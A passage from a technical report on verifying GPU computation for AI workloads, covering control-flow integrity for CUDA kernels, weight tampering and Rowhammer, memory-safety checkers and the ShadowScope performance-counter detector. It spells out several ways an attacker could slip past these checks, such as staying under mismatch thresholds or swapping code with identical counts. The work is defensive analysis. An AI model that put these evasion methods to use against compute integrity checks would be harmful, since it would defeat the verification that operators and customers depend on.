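The key is necessary because the record is in ordinary GPU memory. Santos-Grueiro also tested a simpler defence that compares the return address with an unprotected copy. An attacker who changed both to the same value passed that check.

The system derives a list of permitted targets for each indirect jump site from tables and other metadata in the binary. It rejects a jump to any function not on that site's list, even if the function is a legitimate target elsewhere in the program.

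#### Sites that cannot be analysed

Some binaries do not contain enough information to work out the permitted targets. The system could accept any target there, but the check would then be meaningless. It instead gives each site one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Protected | The system checks the jump before it happens |
| Fixed edge | The code itself fixes the target |
| No surface | The code contains no jump of this kind |
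| Unsupported | The jump exists, but its permitted targets are unclear |
| Excluded | The user's settings turn the check off |
| Fallback | The system could not analyse the code safely |

Only the first outcome counts as protection. A cautious operator can refuse to run programs with unsupported sites. An attestation verifier needs a similar list of the jumps for which the reference graph has no definite targets, because a trace proves little at those jumps.

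### What 77 binaries contained

Santos-Grueiro ran the analysis on 77 CUDA binaries and found 51,621 control-flow sites. Of these, 1,343 were returns (2.6 percent) and 160 were indirect calls or jumps (0.3 percent). Most of the others were direct branches and calls, whose targets are fixed in the code.

| Group | Binaries | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample programs and standard benchmarks | 35 | 328 |
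| Programs and extensions supplied as binaries | 20 | 19 |
| CUDA utilities | 12 | 0 |
| Test programs made for the study | 9 | 62 |
| NVIDIA's device runtime library | 1 | 934 |

One library therefore accounts for 70 percent of the returns. Santos-Grueiro also examined 53 kernels compiled with Triton, a language for writing AI kernels, and found no returns. In a separate audit of 125 artifact classifications, 86 had no returns or indirect jumps to attack, 22 had only returns, 4 had only indirect jumps and 13 had both.

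The way compilers use GPU hardware helps explain the low numbers. *GPUArmor* (Tarek Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) notes that CUDA compilers inline functions aggressively, and that GPUs have so many registers that values rarely have to move to memory. None of the 28 kernels studied, which came from scientific computing, 5G decoding and graphics, used the thread-private memory where a kernel would save a return address.

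The 77 binaries are not a representative sample of AI software, however, and the audit found that returns are common in some code. Of 836 functions, 440 contained returns that the system checked. An attacker can hijack a return only if the compiler saved the return address in memory, a bug lets the attacker overwrite it, and the kernel loads it back before returning. Santos-Grueiro found third-party binaries that save return addresses in writable memory, but did not show that an attacker could redirect a return in any of them.

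#### A smaller reference and a smaller trace

Few indirect jumps also mean a small reference graph. The system recovered 154 entries listing permitted targets, and 15 more were unsupported. The median list contained one function and the longest ten. In a more detailed count, 118 entries had a single target and 45 had several, which left an attacker 94 wrong but permitted alternatives. For example, if a kernel uses an indirect jump to choose between adding and multiplying, an attacker can change the choice and still pass the check.

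A tracer could record far less data by logging only returns and indirect jumps, which together make up 2.9 percent of the control-flow sites. If they also made up 2.9 percent of the jumps executed during a run, the H100 in the earlier estimate would execute about 100 million of them per second. With 16-byte records, the trace would shrink from 58 GB/s to 1.7 GB/s, which would fit through the encrypted link to the CPU. A kernel without returns or indirect jumps would produce an empty trace.

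The smaller trace would reveal most hijacks but omit every ordinary branch, so the verifier could no longer tell that a loop had run too many times or that an ordinary user's request had gone to the privileged command B.

### Attacks stopped and the cost of stopping them

The CFI system performed 52.2 million checks during the tests, 38.3 million of them on returns. Santos-Grueiro ran each attack without protection, then in a mode that only records violations, and finally with enforcement. At protected sites, the system recorded and stopped all seven attacks on returns, all seven on indirect jumps and all five on its own records. It also let 20 legitimate test cases run correctly.

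Santos-Grueiro also tested the system on two published simulators from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, deliberately corrupting function pointers in each. The system stopped the kernels before they used those pointers. The tests show that real programs contain the kind of jump the system protects, but not that these programs have a bug that would let an attacker change the pointers.

NVBit caused nearly all of the CFI system's ninefold to tenfold slowdown. To avoid this overhead, Santos-Grueiro also wrote the checks directly into the machine code. On two very short kernels, the NVBit version took 99 times as long as the original, while two kinds of direct patch took 0.95 and 0.27 times as long. Adding checks should not make a kernel faster, and Santos-Grueiro takes these figures only as evidence that NVBit's overhead had disappeared. It remains unknown how much direct patches slow large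 programs. The patching tool found sites it could protect in only 17 of 59 real binaries.

### Enforcement in place of a trace

The CFI system protects a program while it runs but gives a remote verifier no evidence. It counts its checks and records the first violation, but a hijacked kernel could alter these logs, which are not signed with a trusted key. The checks don't rely on the logs, so altering them would not weaken enforcement.

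Enforcement could still replace part of a trace. A developer could add the checks to a kernel in advance, and a trusted component could then sign the hash of the modified code, the launch settings and a statement that the kernel finished without a violation. The verifier could infer that every protected return and indirect jump went to a permitted target, without a record of the path. Each launch would need little more than the 64-byte entry in the earlier launch log. This would not work with the NVBit version, because it generates the modified code on the device during the run.

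The inference also requires protecting the hashed code and the secret key, but current NVIDIA GPUs lack the necessary protections. The verifier would also need to know which sites were unsupported.

Even then, the verifier would learn only that the kernel took some permitted path, not whether that path was right for the request. The verifier may also discover a forbidden jump only after the application has used the result, whereas the CFI system stops the jump before it does any damage.

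### A correct path with the wrong weights

Matrix multiplication is the main operation in most neural networks, and its path normally depends only on the size of the matrices. In the following simplified kernel, each thread computes one output:

```
P:  sum = 0, k = 0
Q:  sum = sum + W[thread][k] * x[k]
    k = k + 1
    if k < 2, repeat Q
R:  y[thread] = sum
```

Suppose the input x is (1, 2), and the weights are (2, 1) for thread 0 and (0, 3) for thread 1. The outputs are scores for two answers, and the application chooses the answer with the higher score. An attacker swaps the two rows of weights.

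| Record | Block | Active mask | Sums with the original weights | Sums with the swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 00000003 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | Q | 00000003 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | Q | 00000003 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 |
| 4 | R | 00000003 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 |

The application now chooses the first answer instead of the second, but the blocks and masks are identical, so a hash of the path would be too. The kernel's code hash and launch dimensions would also be the same. Changing the input or pointing the kernel to another matrix of the same size would also leave the path unchanged. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that an attacker can replace a kernel's instructions without changing its control flow. A path record would miss that change, though a code hash would detect it.

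A fixed path is easy to check, but its trace contains no information about the data. A verifier who knows the code and the matrix size can predict the whole trace, so a matching trace assures the verifier only that nobody redirected the kernel. Traces of kernels that branch on their data, such as some sorting kernels, reveal more.

#### Damage that outlasts the hijack

In an attack like Guo and colleagues', one kernel could take a forbidden path and change the weights. The altered weights would stay in GPU memory, and every later kernel would use them while following its normal path. A verifier that traced only a small random sample of launches would probably miss the hijacked one, and all the traces from later launches would look correct.

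An attacker may be able to do damage without hijacking control flow. Rowhammer attacks read certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin et al., 2025) used this method to flip up to eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, and showed that such changes can reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. The evidence was limited because the team tested only one GPU, as *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown et al.) notes.

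Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude data-only attacks inside the GPU from WarpGuard's scope and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown them to be practical. *GPUHammer* is evidence against this if bit flips count as data-only attacks. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (2026) is about attacks on CUDA programs that change data other than jump targets.

To detect changed weights, a verifier needs a measurement of the weights themselves, such as a signed hash. Graviton's command for hashing GPU memory could be the basis for one. But a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an H100 needs at least 5 milliseconds just to read them. Generating text for a single user also requires reading nearly all the weights for each token, so hashing them again before every token would roughly double the generation time at best. Hashing the weights once after loading and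 then blocking writes to them would be faster. Because Rowhammer can flip bits in memory that the attacker is not allowed to write to, the trusted component would also have to repeat the hash occasionally.

### Preventing the memory error

Memory-safety tools aim to stop a faulty write before it affects a jump or data. Many record the start and size of each buffer and check every access against these limits. If a 1,024-byte buffer starts at address 4,096, its last valid byte is at 5,119, so the tool would reject a write to 5,120. This protects weights as well as return addresses. The following comparison assumes that each method works perfectly and covers the affected code.

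| What happens | CFI | Path record | Memory-safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overflow changes a return address | Stops the jump | Shows the jump | Catches the write |
| An overflow increases a loop limit | No violation | Shows extra iterations | Catches the write |
| An overflow changes the weights | No violation | No change | Catches the write |
| Rowhammer changes the weights | No violation | No change | No violation |
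| The operator loads different weights | No violation | No change | No violation |

NVIDIA's CUDA software includes *Compute Sanitizer*, which checks for out-of-bounds accesses. It is mainly a testing tool, and NVIDIA warns that it can miss real errors. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) found systematic gaps in Compute Sanitizer's coverage on three GPU platforms.

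Newer tools are fast enough that operators might leave them on in normal use. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds checks that run on existing NVIDIA GPUs. Across 44 programs, including two Llama language models, the checks slowed execution by 13 percent on average and increased memory use by 0.3 percent. In security tests on 33 programs, *CuSafe* had the best coverage of any existing GPU checker.

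GPUArmor would need new hardware. It adds instructions that look up and check a buffer's limits, and a small cache for the limits a kernel has used recently. The average slowdown in simulations was 8 percent, compared with nearly 36 percent for cuCatch, the same team's earlier software-only tool. The checks added relatively little time because reads and writes to the GPU's main memory made up only 6 percent of the instructions in the tested kernels. A variant that works on existing binaries slowed them by 2.2 percent. It gives each buffer and its pointers a matching tag, so it can miss an error when two buffers have the same tag.

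Developers can also try to prove before a launch that a kernel has no memory errors, as Honeycomb does for writes outside an application's memory. *KernelArmor* (2026) uses AI agents to produce such proofs for existing CUDA code. A proof covers every run that meets its stated conditions, whereas run-time tools find only the errors that a particular input and thread order trigger. A verifier who knew the kernel's hash could check the proof once, but would still need evidence that each launch met the conditions.

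## ShadowScope and performance counters as evidence

Performance counters produce far less data than a trace because each one keeps only a running total of one kind of event. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks on running kernels by comparing their counter readings with those from trusted runs.

### What counters and samples record

On NVIDIA GPUs, developers read the counters through CUPTI, a library for building profilers, or through Nsight Compute. NVIDIA lists instructions, memory loads and stores, cache hits and divergent branches among the events that CUPTI can count. It offers four main kinds of measurement:

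| Method | What it records | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Range profiling | One total per counter | Once per kernel launch or group of launches |
| Performance-monitor sampling | Counter values and a timestamp | At fixed intervals |
| Program-counter sampling | The address one warp has reached, and why it is waiting if it is stalled | Every 32 to 2.1 billion cycles on each SM |
| Instruction-level metrics | How often each instruction ran | At every execution, using added code |

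NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* says that hardware counters add very little overhead, but the GPU can collect only a limited number at once. If a developer requests more, Nsight Compute runs the kernel several times, restoring its memory before each repeat, and combines counts from the different runs into one profile. A verifier who wanted evidence about one particular run would have to choose counters that fit into a single pass.

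Instruction-level metrics avoid the limit on hardware counters because CUPTI modifies the kernel to collect them, much as NVBit does. They are close to what *ENOLA* reports, which is one count per basic block. For the toy program, they would show how often warps ran the privileged command B, but not in what order. They also have the highest overhead of any method in NVIDIA's guide.

#### Sampling the program counter

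In program-counter sampling, each SM picks a random active warp at a fixed interval and records the address of its current instruction while the kernel keeps running. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes an older interface that sampled the warps in turn and forced kernels to run one at a time.

A single sample can reveal a hijack if it contains an address that the kernel should never reach, such as the function sum2 in WarpGuard's test. However, short detours are easy to miss. In the H100 matrix multiplication that Siavashi and colleagues profiled, about nine warps were active per SM, and each issued an instruction every 20.85 cycles. If one hijacked warp executed 100 extra instructions at that pace, its detour would last about 2,085 cycles. With one sample every 1,024 cycles, the SM would take two samples in that time, and each would have a one in nine chance of picking the hijacked warp. The chance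 of catching it is

1 − (8/9)² ≈ 21 percent.

Sampling more often would improve the odds, but NVIDIA warns that short intervals can overflow the buffer and lose samples. CUPTI reports how many it dropped. The samples have no time resolution, so a verifier cannot reconstruct the execution path from them. CUPTI identifies the sampled binary by a CRC, a checksum meant to detect accidental errors, so an attacker could build a different binary with the same CRC.

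#### Who may read them

Counters can leak information between programs that share a GPU. After researchers demonstrated this in 2018, NVIDIA made the counters available only to administrators by default. Since driver version R610, a Linux administrator can grant other users narrower permissions, for example to profile only their own GPU context (the state that belongs to one application). CC mode disables the counters.

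These rules protect users from one another, but the operator still controls which readings a remote verifier receives. Nsight Compute also loads its measurement library into the application's process, where a hijacked application could change the readings.

### Two kernels with equal counts

Even genuine readings do not identify the code that produced them. Here are two kernels in simplified form:

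```
Add                       Subtract
load a[i]                 load a[i]
load b[i]                 load b[i]
x = a[i] + b[i]           x = a[i] - b[i]
store x in y[i]           store x in y[i]
end                       end
```

With 4,096 blocks of 256 threads, each launch has 32,768 warps, and the counters show:

| Counter | Add | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Warp instructions executed | 163,840 | 163,840 |
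| Load instructions | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Store instructions | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Atomic operations | 0 | 0 |

More counters would not help, because both kernels access the same addresses in the same order and use the same arithmetic units. Their cache, memory and timing readings should therefore match too. A code hash would distinguish the kernels.

The same problem affects paths within one kernel. If B and C in the toy program contain the same mix of instructions, sending an ordinary user's request to B leaves every total unchanged.

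Unequal counts can show that a run differed from the expected one. In the thread trace example, changing the loop counter from 3 to 5 adds eight instructions per wave, which an instruction counter would detect. But matching counts cannot prove that the expected code ran.

The wait loops in recent AI kernels run a varying number of times, so counts can differ even when nobody has tampered with the kernel. A verifier therefore has to allow some variation, and an attacker can hide small changes within it.

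### How ShadowScope checks a run

Almusaddar and colleagues, from Binghamton University and the University of California, Riverside, look at how the counts change during a run as well as how high they get. Earlier researchers checked programs on simple CPUs and embedded devices by comparing the power use, electromagnetic signals or counter readings with a *golden model*, a reference recorded during trusted runs. A single reference for a whole GPU program would be fragile because scheduling changes when its phases start and how long they last, so ShadowScope divides the program into segments and checks each separately.

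1. The application launches a small marker kernel before and after each kernel it wants to check. The marker performs atomic compare-and-swap operations, which update a value in memory only if it has not changed in the meantime. Ordinary kernels rarely use these, so the marker causes a visible spike in their counter.
2. A CPU thread repeatedly reads four counters while the GPU works. To detect hijacked kernels, it reads instructions executed, loads, stores and compare-and-swap operations. On a V100 with 80 SMs, each reading consists of 320 values.
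3. The validator, a Python program, splits the readings at the spikes and selects a stored reference for each segment. The markers can also encode the kernel's launch dimensions and input size, which helps the validator choose the right reference.
4. The validator slides each segment along its reference to find the best alignment and calculates their correlation. A value above 0.8 counts as a match.
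5. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. The validator ignores up to three, since noise can cause occasional mismatches.

In one test, the image classifier CifarNet normally produced eight segments. An attack removed the second kernel, which shifted all later segments forward and changed the pattern of instruction counts.

Both thresholds leave room for an attacker. If each mismatch corresponds to one segment, an attacker could alter three launches in a row, leave the fourth alone and repeat the pattern without raising an alarm. The correlation is also a weak test of quantity, because a standard correlation coefficient compares the shape of two series and ignores their scale. Readings of 10, 20, 30 and 20 correlate perfectly with 20, 40, 60 and 40, so a kernel that did twice the work throughout could still match its reference.

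### Detection rates on a V100 and an RTX 4060

Almusaddar and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. For each program, they collected 100 traces to build the reference, another 100 from normal runs, and another 100 from runs under attack.

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that redirects a kernel | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% |
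| Skipped neural network layer | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |
| Memory slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% |

The results behind the averages varied widely between programs. Four of the seven programs in the buffer overflow test had no false alarms. For sortingNetworks, the worst case, ShadowScope detected 87 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 25 percent of normal runs. Among the neural networks, it detected every attack on AlexNet and SqueezeNet, with false alarms on less than 1 percent of normal runs. For ResNet-50, it detected 89 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 4 percent of normal runs.

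#### Too few readings from short kernels

Almusaddar and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to sparse sampling. They found that accuracy fell when a kernel produced fewer than 50 samples. Some kernels in sortingNetworks finished before ShadowScope had taken 20, too few for a reliable comparison. The compression program huffman had a false-alarm rate of 12 percent in both memory tests.

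The kernels in Asad and Grunseid's text-generation test ran for an average of 14 microseconds, so taking 50 readings from each would require about 3.6 million readings per second. Adding a marker before and after each of the 181 kernels would add 362 launches per step, unless neighbouring kernels shared a marker.

#### What the memory tests detected

The Rowhammer and slowdown tests used different counters, which measure reads from the GPU's main memory and level 2 cache. Both attacks bypass the cache and read memory in unusual patterns. ShadowScope detected these patterns almost every time, while path records miss Rowhammer attacks.

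However, ShadowScope detects the hammering rather than any bit flips it causes, and the paper does not report whether any bits flipped. If an attacker changed a model's weights while ShadowScope was not monitoring, later runs would read the altered weights in the usual pattern, so they should still match their references.

#### Other kernels on the same GPU

To measure the effect of sharing a GPU, the team ran AlexNet alongside other programs and compared 20 traces from each setting with the normal ones. They used dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses two series in time to find how closely they can match. A score of 1 means the two series are identical.

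| AlexNet runs | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.982 |
| With further copies of AlexNet | 0.953 |
| With a vector addition program | 0.897 |

The paper describes ShadowScope as robust to such interference. It acknowledges that the lowest score could mean more false alarms but does not measure how many. The 0.8 threshold applies to correlation, so these DTW scores do not show how often a normal run would fail the actual check.

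#### A discontinued interface

The software version cannot run unchanged on current CUDA releases because it reads the counters through CUPTI's Event API, which NVIDIA removed in CUDA 13.0. It is also unclear how the team used this API on the RTX 4060, an Ada-generation GPU, because NVIDIA's requirements for an earlier CUPTI release list the Event API only for the Kepler to Volta generations.

On newer GPUs, performance-monitor sampling could remove the need for a CPU thread to trigger each reading, because the hardware takes timestamped samples at regular intervals. In CUDA 13.5, NVIDIA also added access to eight counters for trigger instructions, which exist only so that a profiler can count them. These instructions would make cleaner markers than atomic operations, but the release notes mention the counters only for range profiling, which gives one total and no timeline.

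### Moving the check onto the chip

Almusaddar and colleagues propose new hardware, ShadowScope+, to avoid slow readings and keep the CPU out of the comparison. Each SM gets eight 32-bit counters, and firmware chooses which events they count. At the end of every sampling window, the SM sends its counts and a timestamp to a validator circuit elsewhere on the chip, then resets the counters.

The validator adds the counts from all active SMs for the same window. It gets the expected number of SMs from the hardware that assigns thread blocks, so it can detect when the total is complete. It then subtracts each counter's total from a reference value in GPU memory. If the difference is too large, the validator stops the kernel and notifies the CPU through the GPU driver.

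This needs far less bandwidth than a trace. A set of eight counts and a timestamp takes 36 bytes. With a window of 1,000 cycles, an H100 running at 1.8 GHz would complete 1.8 million windows per second. Its 132 SMs would send the validator about 8.6 GB/s over the chip's internal network, but the totals across all SMs would take only 65 MB/s. A 14-microsecond kernel would span about 25 windows.

Adding up the counts from all SMs makes small attacks harder to detect, though. Suppose all 132 SMs are equally busy and the validator accepts a 1 percent difference in the total. That tolerance equals 1.32 times the work of one SM, so a hijacked SM could execute twice its normal number of instructions without raising an alarm. Comparing each SM separately would be more sensitive, but thread blocks can run on different SMs each time, so the verifier would need information about how the work was distributed.

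#### Results from a simulated GTX 480

The team tested ShadowScope+ in the simulator GPGPU-Sim, using a model of the GTX 480, a 2010 GPU with 15 SMs. Monitoring slowed six programs by 4.6 percent on average, ranging from 0.4 percent for a sorting program to 9.2 percent for CifarNet. Most of the slowdown came from sending samples and loading references over connections that the kernels also use. The extra circuits would increase the chip's area by 0.03 percent. These figures suggest that the hardware adds little delay and takes little chip area, but they may not hold for an AI GPU with nine times as many SMs and much heavier memory traffic.

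There is less evidence on detection for the hardware version than for the software version. For four programs, the DTW similarity between a normal run and an attacked one was very low, between 0.018 and 0.088. The paper gives no scores for pairs of normal runs and no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear where to set a detection threshold. The circuits it describes subtract one window at a time and could not calculate these DTW scores.

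In the test on skipped layers, AlexNet produced nine segments instead of ten. A launch log would reveal a missing launch more directly. Counters would be useful if the attacker kept the launch but replaced the kernel's code with instructions that do nothing, because a log that relied on an old code hash would miss the change.

### What a remote verifier could rely on

ShadowScope's threat model covers a remote attacker who exploits a bug in a GPU kernel or runs a malicious kernel alongside it. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the counters, the commands that control them and the collected data are safe from tampering. These assumptions suit a cloud customer who worries about other users, but not a verifier who distrusts the operator. In the software version, the operator could switch off the profiler, edit the readings or replay a trace from an earlier run.

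ShadowScope+ removes the CPU from the measurement but keeps its references in ordinary GPU memory. The attacks it is meant to detect exploit kernels that write to the wrong addresses, so a hijacked kernel might be able to overwrite its own reference. The hardware would have to block such writes and check a signature on the reference before using it.

In the software version, a hijacked application could also abuse the markers, because the application launches them and the validator uses them to choose a reference. It could launch one kernel but encode in the markers the settings of another with a similar pattern. A trusted component that controlled launches, like Honeycomb's monitor, could insert the markers instead.

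#### A reference for every input

A kernel's counts depend on the amount of data it processes and sometimes on the data itself. For matrix multiplication, a developer can record one reference for each set of matrix dimensions. As with GPU replay, prompts of varying length would require many references or padding. Kernels that branch on their data, such as sorting kernels, would need wider tolerances.

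References also depend on the hardware and the compiler. A GPU with a different number of SMs or different clock speeds produces a different timeline, and a new compiler version can change the number of instructions. Developers would have to record new references on trusted machines after each such change.

#### Attackers who imitate the reference

None of the four attacks was designed to look normal. The overflow ran the attacker's code, the skipped layer removed work, and the memory attacks caused unusual traffic. High detection rates against these attacks are weak evidence of how well the method would detect an attacker who knows the reference.

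Such an attacker could replace Add with Subtract, which would change every result but none of the counts. For larger changes, the attacker could remove some of the original instructions and add others of the same kind until the readings matched. This would be hard if the kernel still had to produce correct results, but easy if the attacker only wanted to spoil them. The ShadowScope paper mentions an approach from earlier work on detecting malware on CPUs, which is to select counters at random. This could make imitation harder, but it would not help detect the replacement of Add with Subtract.

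#### Alarms without a signature

Neither ShadowScope nor ShadowScope+ signs its result. ShadowScope+ sends its alarm through the GPU driver, so an operator who controls the driver could suppress it. A verifier who received no alarm could not tell whether every kernel had passed, the driver had dropped an alarm, or the validator was off.

The GPU would have to sign a positive statement for every job. It could contain the verifier's nonce, the launch counter, hashes of the kernel and its reference, the thresholds, and the number of windows the validator had checked. The statement would be short, and the readings would stay on the chip. That might make it compatible with CC mode, although a series of passes and failures could still reveal something about the customer's work.

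### False alarms on a busy server

The false-alarm rate averaged 2 percent across the four neural networks. If that rate applies to whole runs, a server that handles 100 requests per second, each in one run, would raise about two false alarms per second, or 172,800 per day. This assumes that nearly all the requests are honest.

Suppose also that an attacker tampers with one run in a million. The server handles 8.64 million runs per day, so the attacker tampers with about 8.6 of them. At a detection rate of 95 percent, ShadowScope catches about 8.2 of these. Only about one alarm in 21,000 is real, so operators would soon stop investigating. If each alarm also stopped the kernel, as it does in ShadowScope+, two legitimate requests would fail every second.

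The rate would have to fall to about 0.00001 percent to produce only one false alarm per day. Tests with 100 normal traces cannot show a rate that low, because even if none raises an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Requiring two consecutive alarms for the same request would cut false alarms to about 3,500 per day, but only if they were independent. They probably are not, since an unusual input or a very short kernel could cause the same mismatch each time.

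An automatic follow-up check would be more practical. The server could rerun each flagged request on a trusted GPU and compare the results, if they were reproducible. This would take about 2 percent more computing. It could instead repeat the request with full tracing on, which would also show where the path changed if the attack happened again. An attacker who imitated the reference would raise no alarm, so the server would also have to recheck some unflagged requests at random.
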